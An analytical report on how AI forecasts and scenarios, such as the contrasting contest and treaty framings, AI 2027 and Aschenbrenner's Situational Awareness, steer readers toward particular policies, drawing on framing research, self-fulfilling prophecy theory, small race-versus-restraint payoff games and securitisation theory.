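# How forecasts and scenarios about AI shape what their readers try to bring about

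## What framing is, and how a forecast can carry a recommendation

In recent years researchers, company heads and government offices have published long accounts of how artificial intelligence may develop. Most focus on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though authors define it differently. Some go on to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The authors give dates, but they also choose where the story starts, which governments and companies matter in it, and what anyone could still do. Psychologists, political scientists and historians have gathered evidence on whether such choices change which outcomes readers pursue or accept, and by how much.

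Take two invented forecasts. Call this one the contest version:

> By the spring of 2029 an American company will have AGI, with a Chinese laboratory four months behind. The country that gets there first will set the terms for everyone else. Washington has two years to make sure that country is the United States.

And this one the treaty version:

> By the spring of 2029 an American company will have AGI, with a Chinese laboratory four months behind. Neither will know how to control what it has built. Washington and Beijing have two years to agree on limits that each can verify.

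Both versions have the same date and the same gap between the two countries. But a reader who takes the contest version seriously will think about power stations, export controls on chips and security at the American laboratory, and will see talks with China as lost time. A reader who takes the treaty version seriously will think about inspectors and chip registers, and will see speed as the mistake. Each forecaster ends with a choice between two outcomes, one of them plainly bad, and leaves the reader to infer the recommendation.

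### Framing, argument and information

In a much-used account, the communication scholar Robert Entman describes framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy (*Framing*, 1993). Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

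A text need not do all four. In the contest version, the problem is coming second, the cause is a rival's progress, and the remedy is to move faster, while the moral judgement is mostly left implicit. In the treaty version, the problem is machines that nobody controls, and the remedy is an agreement.

Entman cautioned that salience depends on the reader as well as the text. Readers can remember a single remark in an obscure passage if it fits their beliefs, and miss a point repeated on every page if it doesn't. A close reading can therefore show how an author framed a matter, but only evidence about readers can show that the framing influenced anyone.

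Researchers use the word "frame" in two senses. Equivalence frames are different wordings of the same facts, such as "200 saved" and "400 die" out of 600 in a well-known problem about a disease. An AI example would be "a 10% chance of catastrophe" and "a 90% chance of avoiding it". An emphasis frame stresses one real consideration over another, so the information differs as well as the wording. Entman cites survey work by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The contest and treaty versions are emphasis frames.

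The distinction affects what an experiment can prove. If people reverse their choice between two equivalent wordings, the wording is probably the cause. If they respond differently to the contest and treaty versions, they may be responding sensibly to different information. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) recounts that some scholars want to stop studying emphasis frames altogether for this reason. Others reply that politicians and journalists seldom just reword the same fact, so experiments on equivalence frames alone would miss most real political speech. In practice, researchers mostly study emphasis frames, which made up about nine in ten of the frames that Brugman and Burgers found in their review of political experiments.

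Even wordings that state the same fact can suggest different opinions. Brugman points out that a speaker who reports two-thirds of voters in favour of a policy, rather than one-third against, gives listeners a hint about the speaker's own view. A forecaster who writes "a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe" rather than "a 10% chance of catastrophe" gives a similar hint.

Framing also differs from changing a reader's mind with a new fact or an argument. A reader who thought Chinese laboratories were four years behind might favour export controls after learning that the gap is four months. If the new figure is true, nobody has manipulated that reader. An argument gives reasons for a conclusion, which readers can inspect. Given the argument that "the leader's advantage will last, because its AI will do the research on the next AI", they can reject the premise. Framing in the narrow sense requires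 no new facts or arguments. It changes which of the things readers already know come to mind when they choose, such as that the two countries compete or that engineers struggle to control advanced systems.

Lecheler (2010), in *Framing politics*, tested by experiment how news frames shift political attitudes. The frames worked partly by changing how important people thought a belief was and partly by changing what they believed, and the change in what they believed explained more of the effect. According to Slothuus, in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, frames also affect opinion through different psychological processes in different people, depending on how politically aware they are and how strong their values are.

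Long documents about AI almost inevitably mix facts, arguments and framing. An author with a hundred pages will report figures, draw conclusions from them, and choose where the story starts, who is in it and how it ends. If a reader finishes with a new opinion, the framing may have contributed a great deal to it or very little. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the framing while holding the facts and arguments fixed, which is easy with three sentences and very hard with a hundred pages.

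### Predictions, scenarios, warnings and plans

Texts about the future also differ in purpose. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts studies of the future by the question a user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. These correspond roughly to a prediction, a conditional scenario and a plan. For writing about AI, it helps to add the warning, which describes what will happen unless somebody acts and which its author hopes will prove false.

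Predictions, scenarios, plans and warnings can fail in different ways. A prediction fails if the event does not happen. A scenario, a step-by-step account of one possible future, fails if its steps do not follow from its assumptions, whatever actually happens. A plan fails if its steps would not reach the goal or if nobody could carry them out. A warning is hard to judge when the event does not happen, since people may have listened or there may never have been any danger.

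Even specialists use "scenario", "prediction" and "projection" inconsistently. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines scenarios as plausible descriptions that are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Börjeson and colleagues deliberately use the word more widely, to cover predictive work, because many practitioners do. Climate scientists have guidelines that reserve "prediction" for probable developments and "projection" for possible ones. Bray and von Storch (2009) surveyed those scientists in *"Prediction" or "Projection"?* and found that about 29% associated projections with probable developments and about 20% associated predictions with possible ones. Readers of essays about AI have no shared glossary, and probably distinguish the terms no more reliably.

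The best-known AI scenario shows how one text can belong to several of these types. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a story with dated events and two endings. They describe it as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and say their goal is predictive accuracy, but they also hope to start a conversation about how to steer toward good futures. Readers can easily take a title with a year in it as a flat prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

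Much the same team followed it in July 2026 with *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario they call a recommendation and not a prediction. It still contains a forecast, because in the story superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in. A plan almost has to include such a forecast, since readers cannot judge a remedy until they know what its author expects to happen otherwise.

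Several other works belong with these two. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) about the good that powerful AI could do, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) about its dangers. *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes the view of AI as a coming superintelligence. Governments write scenarios too. The UK Government Office for Science produced five for 2030, in work it began publishing in 2023.

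### Five questions for reading such a document

A text can contain both predictions and recommendations, whether its author calls it a prediction or a plan. The label is therefore a limited guide, and readers can identify the recommendation more directly by asking five questions.

1. **What is the default path?** This is what the authors say or imply will happen if nobody acts differently. It often goes unlabelled, and a reader can recover it by supposing that every actor in the story simply carries on. In the treaty version, carrying on leads to two systems that nobody controls.

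2. **Who acts?** Washington has a decision to make in both invented forecasts. Beijing is a rival to outrun in one and a partner to bargain with in the other. Courts, voters, other governments and the companies' own staff do nothing in either, and a reader who belongs to one of those groups could fairly conclude that there is nothing for them to do.

3. **How long is left?** A short deadline rules out slow remedies without anyone having to argue against them. Two years is enough for an executive order. It is probably too little to set up a new regulator, and a treaty with inspections would be a stretch. Move the date back ten years and these return as live possibilities, even if every other sentence stays as it was.

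4. **Which options are missing?** The option set is the list of courses of action that the authors treat as available, including those they reject with reasons. A rejected option leaves the reader something to dispute. An option that never appears does not.

5. **What remedy do the authors offer?** They may state it outright, or they may leave it to elimination. If the default path is intolerable, time is short and only two options remain, then any objection to one of them is a recommendation of the other.

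The question about missing options is the hardest to answer from the text alone, because the reader has to know about those options from somewhere else. Entman describes a case from the American debate before the 1991 war with Iraq. Journalists reported real disagreement between two remedies: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the debate because political elites had tacitly agreed not to argue for it, and by the usual standards of journalism a view that no prominent person holds is not news. Without coverage, the idea won too few supporters to put pressure on the elites to take it up, so it stayed out of the news.

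Readers of AI scenarios sometimes notice options that the scenarios leave out. Commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040*, Tóth Csaba praised its detail but objected that it considers many possibilities without including an American government takeover of the AI companies, which politicians would have strong motives to attempt. Whether or not a takeover is a good idea, including it changes how the other options look.

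### Four outcomes that studies measure

A document can influence its readers in at least four ways, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. Readers may come to think an event is more likely, worry about it more, rank it higher against other problems, or act, for example by signing a statement, voting, changing jobs or drafting a bill. Worry and ranking are separate because a person can become more worried about every problem at once but cannot rank every problem higher.

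Researchers can accidentally blur how likely a harm seems with how bad it would be. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments on news about AI risk. In the first, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. The researchers then realised that these ratings might mix likelihood with severity, and asked about the two separately. In the third experiment, participants rated catastrophic risks as clearly less likely than immediate harms such as bias and job losses, but about equal to them in impact.

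Experts' answers also depend on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when participants picked the three risks that most concerned them, but twentieth by rated severity. Part of the gap may come from who answered, because every expert picked top concerns but only those with expertise in a given risk rated its severity. Still, readers would get a different impression of how much overreliance matters depending on which ranking was cited as "what experts think."

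The widest gap is between attitudes and action, and the largest study to show it is on climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Material that provoked negative emotion raised willingness to share climate information online by 12.1 points, but it seemed to reduce support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change.

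To measure action, the researchers let participants work through pages of tedious number-checking, and each page they finished paid for planting a real tree. No intervention got people to finish more pages than the control group, and four, including the negative emotion material, appeared to reduce the number. This may be partly because those four also took the longest, and people will spend only so much time on a survey. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five interventions showed gains, though some of the losses remained.

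Research on political framing has found something similar. Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments and found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. However, the participants in such experiments are mostly ordinary citizens who read a short text once. A legislator's aide or a young researcher choosing a career may read all of *AI 2027* and have far more opportunity to act on it.

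## Theories of how a described future changes what people do

Readers who act on a forecast can make the predicted event more or less likely. Sociologists and political scientists have proposed several ways this could happen, mostly while studying subjects other than AI, such as banks, options markets and nuclear power. Their theories differ on who has to believe the forecast and on what evidence would prove the theory wrong.

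### The self-fulfilling prophecy

The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), explained the best known of these mechanisms with a parable. In 1932, a rumour spreads that the Last National Bank, which is sound, is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money, others see the queue and join it, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Whoever spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right from the start. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads to new behaviour, which makes the belief come true.

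One of Merton's shorter examples resembles the race narrative, in which the United States and China compete to build advanced AI first and the winner gains a lasting advantage. In his example, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps cause it.

People now use Merton's term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for almost any prediction that has consequences. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) narrows it with two tests. First, a different belief would have led to a different outcome, so a bank run qualifies only if the bank would have survived without the rumour. Second, at least some of the people involved must think their belief was a response to the facts when it helped to create them. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but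 they know that this is the reason, so Biggs's definition makes it a convention. Similarly, two governments that race while knowing that each races only because of the other are stuck in a bad arrangement, but they don't meet the second test.

Merton's theory doesn't explain an event that would have happened anyway, and even his own example, bank runs, is a doubtful case. Runs forced some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but Biggs reviews research that found little evidence that they often destroyed sound banks. In the 1930s, including during the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed already differed financially from those that survived. Solvent banks could survive because large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances, kept confidence in them. A government with good intelligence about its rival may be equally hard to panic.

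Still, it can be sensible to act on a rumour one doubts. A depositor who hears that their bank is failing could lose all their money by leaving it there, and waiting for better evidence raises that risk. Withdrawing it takes only a morning, even if the bank turns out to be sound. Biggs sees the same logic in conflicts where attacking by mistake seems less dangerous than holding back by mistake. By this reasoning, officials may act on an essay about a rival's AI programme if it persuades them that the rival could win and that the loss would be permanent, even if they aren't convinced that the rival will win.

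To break such cycles, Merton looked to institutions that remove the reason to panic, and did not expect education to work. American bank suspensions fell from an average of 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929 to 28 a year in the twelve years after the government introduced federal deposit insurance and other banking laws. Insurance probably explains only part of that fall, since runs seem to have caused a small share of the suspensions in the 1920s. For AI, the closest equivalent to deposit insurance would be inspections that let each country see that the other is holding back.

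### A worked example with two states

A small game shows when a change of belief can start a race. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to race. The first state values the four possible outcomes like this, on an arbitrary scale:

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The first state restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **The first state races** | 3 | 2 |

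Let p be the first state's estimate of the chance that the other will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above two-thirds.

Suppose the first state puts p at 0.75. Restraint is worth 3.0 and racing 2.75, so the state restrains. Then its officials read a persuasive essay about how determined the rival is, and lower p to 0.6. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the state races, although the rival's laboratories and intentions have not changed. If the rival has the same payoffs and sees what is happening, it will race too, because racing now gets it 2 and restraint 0. Each state ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had restrained, and the essay appears to have been right about the rival.

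The starting point matters as much as the size of the change. An essay that lowers p by the same 0.15 has no effect on the decision if p falls from 0.95 to 0.8, or if it falls from 0.5 to 0.35, since in the second case the state was going to race anyway.

Suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner can dictate terms to the loser, and the other payoffs stay the same. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and restraint would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible. Even a state that is certain of the other's restraint does better by racing, with 5 against 4. The officials will therefore race whether or not they believe the essay.

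Whether a race forecast is self-fulfilling depends on which game the states are playing. If racing alone is worth 3, the game is what game theorists call a trust game, or stag hunt, and the forecast may be self-fulfilling. If racing alone is worth 5, the forecast is not self-fulfilling, because the race would have happened without it. When both states have those payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Opponents of a pause in AI development usually have something like this in mind when they argue that each country would gain by continuing, even if both would be better off stopping.

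A text can also change what readers believe about the payoffs. Suppose racing alone is worth 3 to each state, but one state comes to believe that it is worth 5 to the other. It will then be sure that the other will race, and will race as well, since racing would give it 2 and holding back would give it 0. A false claim that a race is unavoidable can therefore help to cause one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a fuller version, in which two states either pause or race towards superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how the states value the outcomes, both may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. Under some values, it is a game of trust in which each state prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will exploit it. A race is hardest to avoid when the two are nearly level. If they come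 to see a loss of control as bad enough, pausing becomes the better choice for each.

The same thing happens in the small game. In the version where racing alone is worth 5, a text might convince the first state that its own racing would do it an average of 1.5 points of damage through systems that nobody controls. Racing would then be worth 3.5 if its rival shows restraint and 0.5 if the rival races. Restraint would be the better choice whenever p is above one half, so beliefs about the rival would matter again.

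In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states that feel sure superintelligence is achievable race more readily, while moderate uncertainty widens the conditions under which a pause makes sense. A forecast could therefore encourage a race without mentioning a rival, by making states surer that superintelligence is achievable. The model has only two states and an all-or-nothing choice, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a pause currently looks limited, though they think it is growing as more people take the danger seriously. The model shows that a pause can be in a state's interest, but it doesn't show that the real payoffs make it so.

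### Promises that become requirements

A forecast can also attract people. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how statements about future technology steer work, justify it and bring in money. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, a 2006 journal editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues, set out the field's programme. Van Lente had already argued its central idea, that promises turn into requirements, in *Promising technology* (1993).

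Suppose a company tells its investors that it will have AGI by 2029, and they put in money on that basis. Rival companies find it awkward to give their own investors a later date, and a ministry starts planning power stations to match. Two years later, 2029 has become a deadline that the company has to meet or explain missing, and a manager who asks for a slower schedule has to argue against it. All of this can happen without anyone being afraid or having checked whether the date was realistic.

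Van Lente followed the process at three levels: a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the growth of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. At AKZO, expectations shaped the agenda and protected the project. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most early on, when a technology has not yet proved useful but somebody must keep investing in it.

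Moore's law is probably the most familiar example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers began planning around that pace, partly because a firm that fell behind would lose customers to competitors that kept up. The shared expectation helped the industry stay on schedule, but only because the doubling was physically possible. A similar law for batteries would have failed no matter how many firms believed in it.

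The theory predicts that people will put money and effort into a promised technology before there is evidence that it works. If funders mostly waited for results, that would count against the theory. It does not predict that the promise will come true. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers in the field, describes expectations as decisive for a technology's fortunes but also observes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what follows. These claims are compatible if expectations determine what people try but have less influence on what succeeds.

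The effect of a promise also depends on who makes it. Pollock and Williams, in *The Business of Expectations*, find that promises differ in kind and effect even within one group of professional forecasters, industry analysts such as Gartner. Competition can also favour optimists without anyone lying. Biggs describes homeopaths whose remedies have no physical effect. The most enthusiastic get the best results, through the placebo effect, so they prosper while their cautious colleagues fail. AI companies that compete for investment may face a similar pressure to announce early dates.

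Policy can also shape forecasts. For *WHO and artificial intelligence*, Tucker (2025) read all eight reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) published from its foresight exercises between 2021 and 2024. The reports rarely mentioned human-like or world-changing AI, and did so only in their introductions, to justify the urgency of the exercise. The main text dealt with specific uses of AI in health care and practical obstacles such as poor data. Tucker argues that the WHO chose framing, methods and experts that supported its existing priorities. If so, a government that later cited one of these reports when following WHO policy might have followed it anyway. Tucker studied only the reports, so the paper cannot establish how much influence they had.

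### Models that change what they model

The sociologist of science Donald MacKenzie examined a theory whose users could lose money if it was wrong in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a mathematical theory of what options should cost. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price in the future. The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago the same year, and traders began to use the theory. MacKenzie asks whether it described prices or helped to create them. The second possibility is called performativity.

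MacKenzie distinguishes levels of influence that a theory can have on the events it describes, and these apply equally well to AI forecasts. At the weakest level, people use the theory in practice. At the next, their use of it makes a difference to what happens. Beyond that, the difference may bring events closer to what the theory describes or take them further away. A minister quoting a forecast in a speech is evidence of only the weakest level, because the minister may have already made the decision and then looked for something to cite. MacKenzie gives the example of American auctions of radio spectrum. Economists celebrate these auctions as a success for game theory, but two historians of economics have in effect portrayed them as auctions that would have turned out much the same without it.

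MacKenzie argues that authority alone cannot make a theory true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave double the correct price, traders might have used it for a while. But those who bought at its prices would have kept losing money, and others would have found ways to profit from the error. Biggs reports a similar limit in an experiment on a music website. Researchers reversed the popularity rankings, so the most downloaded songs appeared to be the least downloaded. The worst songs gained popularity and the best ones lost it, but over time the very best recovered.

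A wrong belief about an AI race may last longer than a wrong option price. Traders find out within days or months that they are losing money, but a government that overestimates its rival may never discover its mistake, because its own programme gives the rival a reason to speed up, which can make the estimate look correct.

A model can be performative even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it. MacKenzie points out that this can happen once people have built the model into software or routine procedure. For example, if a ministry based its procurement schedule on an assumed arrival date for AGI, that date could keep affecting spending after the officials who chose it had left.

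### National visions of technology

The beliefs discussed so far have been fairly specific, about a bank, a date or a price. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim studied sociotechnical imaginaries, their term for broader visions of a desirable society that a nation shares and tries to realise through science and technology. Their 2009 paper *Containing the Atom* compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American institutions treated it as a dangerous force that a responsible state had to contain, while South Korean institutions treated it as a means of national development. Officials and citizens in the two countries argued about different things, even though the physics was the same.

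In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach applied the idea to the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. The four governments tell very similar stories, in which AI is coming whatever anyone does, it will disrupt everything, other countries are competing, and so the nation's leaders must act. They differ much more over what kind of society AI should serve. Bareis and Katzenbach stress that national strategies are unusual texts because the governments that publish them can also fund and regulate what they describe.

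If imaginaries influence policy, countries that face the same technology should make different choices, and those choices should fit their visions. Evidence that the four governments spent their AI money on much the same things, or that officials settled the budget before writing the vision, would count against the theory. Comparing strategy documents cannot rule out either possibility. The theory is also hard to test because it describes whole national cultures, which change slowly, and because a researcher who knows a country's policy can nearly always find a vision to match. It is probably more useful for explaining why an essay appeals to readers in Washington but not to readers in Berlin than for measuring what the essay changed.

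### Threats and exceptional measures

Securitisation theory concerns descriptions of threats to survival. *Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the standard account. In a "securitising move", a speaker declares that something valuable, usually the state, faces a threat to its existence and that normal rules must therefore be set aside. The move succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. Leaders can then use secrecy, emergency powers or force that the public would otherwise resist.

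Both of the invented forecasts that opened this report could serve as such a move. In the contest version, American power is under threat, and the exceptional measure might be a secret government project. In the treaty version, everyone's safety is under threat, and the measure might be foreign inspectors in private laboratories. Critics have applied the theory mainly to texts like the contest version, such as Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, but a warning about human extinction fits the definition equally well.

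An audience that was unmoved by the claim would count against the theory in a particular case, as would one that accepted the claim but then passed an ordinary law after an ordinary debate. Exceptional measures adopted without any such claim beforehand would also be hard for the theory to explain. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally prefer issues to stay within normal politics, but the theory deliberately leaves aside whether the threat is real. Showing that an author has securitised AI therefore does not show that the author exaggerates.

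### Warnings that defeat themselves

In a footnote, Merton described the opposite of the self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because people hear it and change their behavior. *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, describes a related effect in finance, where people's use of a model undermines the model's assumptions. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary failure, since markets seldom behave exactly as a model assumes. Likewise, a warning about AI defeats itself only if the harm is prevented because people reacted to the warning.

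The same text can give a state reasons both to race and to restrain itself. In the first game, where racing alone is worth 3, an essay that lowers p from 0.75 to 0.6 leads the first state to race. But if the essay also convinces officials that racing is more dangerous than they had thought, and this lowers the value they expect from racing by half a point, the result changes. Racing is now worth 2.5 if the other state restrains itself and 1.5 if it races, which averages 2.1 when p is 0.6. Restraint is still worth 2.4, so the first state restrains itself.

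This makes outcomes very hard to interpret. If a race follows a forecast of a race, the forecast may have caused it, or the states may have been in the game where racing is always the better choice. If no race follows, the forecast may have helped prevent one or may have been wrong, as with any warning that is not borne out. The people involved can't reliably say what caused a race, because in a self-fulfilling prophecy they sincerely think they were responding to the facts.

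Researchers therefore need some idea of what would have happened without the text. Comparing events before and after people adopt a theory helps a little, but as MacKenzie says of option prices, a change in the expected direction is consistent with performativity and does not prove it. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that assign beliefs at random. In some that Biggs reviews, researchers told teachers that certain pupils, actually chosen at random, had unusual promise. Under the best conditions, those pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests than the rest. The false belief became partly true, but the effect was modest, and outside such experiments teachers' expectations were mostly accurate to begin with.

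No one can randomly assign forecasts to governments, so researchers have to infer a forecast's influence from other evidence: whether officials had decided before it appeared, whether they changed a draft after reading it, and what a similar government did without seeing it.

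## Close reading of four works that argue for a course of action

Four well-known works on advanced AI end with very different advice. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner wants the American government to lead a crash project to build AGI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI and stay ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to adopt AI gradually and prepare for accidents and misuse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to advanced AI development. The five questions from the start of this report help show how each author reaches their conclusion.

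| | Default path | Time left | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner | American companies leak their secrets to China, and the government steps in late | AGI by 2027, superintelligence by 2030 | A government-led project and a lead of about two years |
| Amodei (2024) | Markets deliver great benefits, but democracies may not end up in charge | Powerful AI possibly from 2026 | A coalition of democracies that outpaces its rivals |
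| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI spreads slowly through the economy under human control | Decades | Resilience and gradual adoption |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Somebody builds superintelligence and everyone dies | No date | An international halt |

The other two questions, who acts and which options are missing, take more reading.

### From trend lines to a national project

Aschenbrenner wrote for people with influence. Fortune (2025) compares the series to the "Long Telegram", in which the American diplomat George Kennan tried to alert the Washington elite to the Soviet threat. Kannegieter (2024) points out in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the forecast, because he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

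Aschenbrenner begins his argument, in the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, by counting "orders of magnitude", or tenfold increases, in the effective computing power behind leading models. The computing power used for training had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added roughly as much again. He expects a total increase of three to six orders of magnitude over the four years to the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five, or 100,000-fold.

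That best guess is high by his own figures. The computing cluster he considers very likely adds two orders of magnitude, and his best guess for algorithms adds another two, for a 10,000-fold increase in total. To get to five orders of magnitude, he needs a larger cluster, costing over $100 billion, which he calls only plausible.

He then relates computing power to ability by comparing models to schoolchildren. GPT-2, from 2019, was roughly a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, was a smart high-school student, so another jump of that size should produce something that can do an AI researcher's job. Aschenbrenner admits that the comparison is flawed, that the error bars are large, and that progress could stall if companies run out of training data.

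The later steps depend less on measurement. Once AI can do AI research, hundreds of millions of copies might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and superintelligence would follow. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that whoever has superintelligence would dominate everyone else militarily. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed a huge Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough.

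Aschenbrenner thinks China has not yet made a serious attempt to compete in AI but will once its leaders grasp what is at stake. He expects it to build power stations faster than the United States can and to steal algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories. He argues that private companies could not keep out Chinese intelligence, and that a chief executive should not command a weapon as powerful as superintelligence. He therefore expects the US government to take over its development by 2027 or 2028, in what he calls The Project.

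### Where the forecast becomes a recommendation

Aschenbrenner says twice in the chapter *IV. The Project* that his main claim is descriptive, and parts of the chapter are. He recalls that American officials were still dismissing Covid in February 2020, and that within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects a similarly abrupt reaction to AI. This is a claim about how frightened governments behave, and it could be true even if The Project were a terrible idea.

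But in the same chapter he writes repeatedly about what "we will need the government" to do, from stopping spies to managing the dangers of superintelligence. At one point he writes that the AGI project "will need to be, will be" a defence project, which is both a recommendation and a forecast. He calls The Project the only plausible response and, a few pages later, the only sane option.

The forecast and the recommendation come together only near the end of the chapter. If a government project is inevitable, he reasons, an earlier one seems better, because officials would have a couple of years to secure the laboratories and build a working organisation. This gives readers of the forecast something to lobby for. The reasoning is sound if the project is inevitable, but if it is only likely, people who campaign for an early start may bring about a project that would otherwise never have happened.

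*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked Aschenbrenner's predictions in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or stayed on track, but most of the political ones had not. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and export controls had become looser. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so The Project could still happen. But AI has roughly kept to his schedule without it, which weakens the claim that AI progress will bring it about. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* had already accepted his premises about investment, AGI and military competition but disputed that a government takeover follows from them.

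### The options he rejects

Aschenbrenner gives reasons against most of the alternatives. He opposes leaving superintelligence to private companies because their security is weak, they have commercial reasons to race each other, and their chief executives could become powerful enough to overthrow the government. He thinks regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but he expects the rush from AGI to superintelligence to be more like fighting a war. He also argues that publishing the models openly would give them to terrorists and to China, which could then outbuild the United States.

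Aschenbrenner's most careful argument is against a treaty. In the 1980s the Americans and Soviets could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating and building a few more. In a world with no warheads, a cheat who built a few would dominate everyone. He thinks AI is like that world. If a lead of months is decisive, each government will be tempted to start a secret crash programme and will fear that the other already has.

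He does want an agreement with China eventually, once the United States is clearly winning and China knows it has lost. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own programme.

Aschenbrenner gives a pause much less attention. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, he describes people who call for an indefinite pause as "clearly not the way", and says that America cannot simply pause because it must lead. In a note to *IIIc. Superalignment*, he mentions that he has strongly argued against a pause, but doesn't repeat the arguments. Yet he favours short delays, provided the United States has pulled ahead first. With a two-year lead, he argues, it could stop for six months at a dangerous moment to check that its systems were safe, but with a two-month lead it would not dare.

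Readers who accept all this will probably stop considering any law that takes years to pass, or any talks with China held before the race is decided. They may also stop thinking about most other people. Aschenbrenner believes that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is coming, and that the fate of the world rests on them for the next few years. In his scenario, Congress pays for The Project, allies contribute chips and researchers, and voters have almost no role.

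### The securitisation critique

Deogin (2024) published the most detailed attack on this framing a month later in *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI safety write. The post applies securitisation theory and relies heavily on a doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears (2023), which studied ten attempts to have a danger treated as a threat to all of humanity. The dangers included atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and global warming. On Deogin's reading, the attempts failed when the great powers came to see the issue as one of national survival instead, as happened with the Baruch plan for international control of atomic energy. Efforts on the ozone hole, and to some extent on biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons, were more successful.

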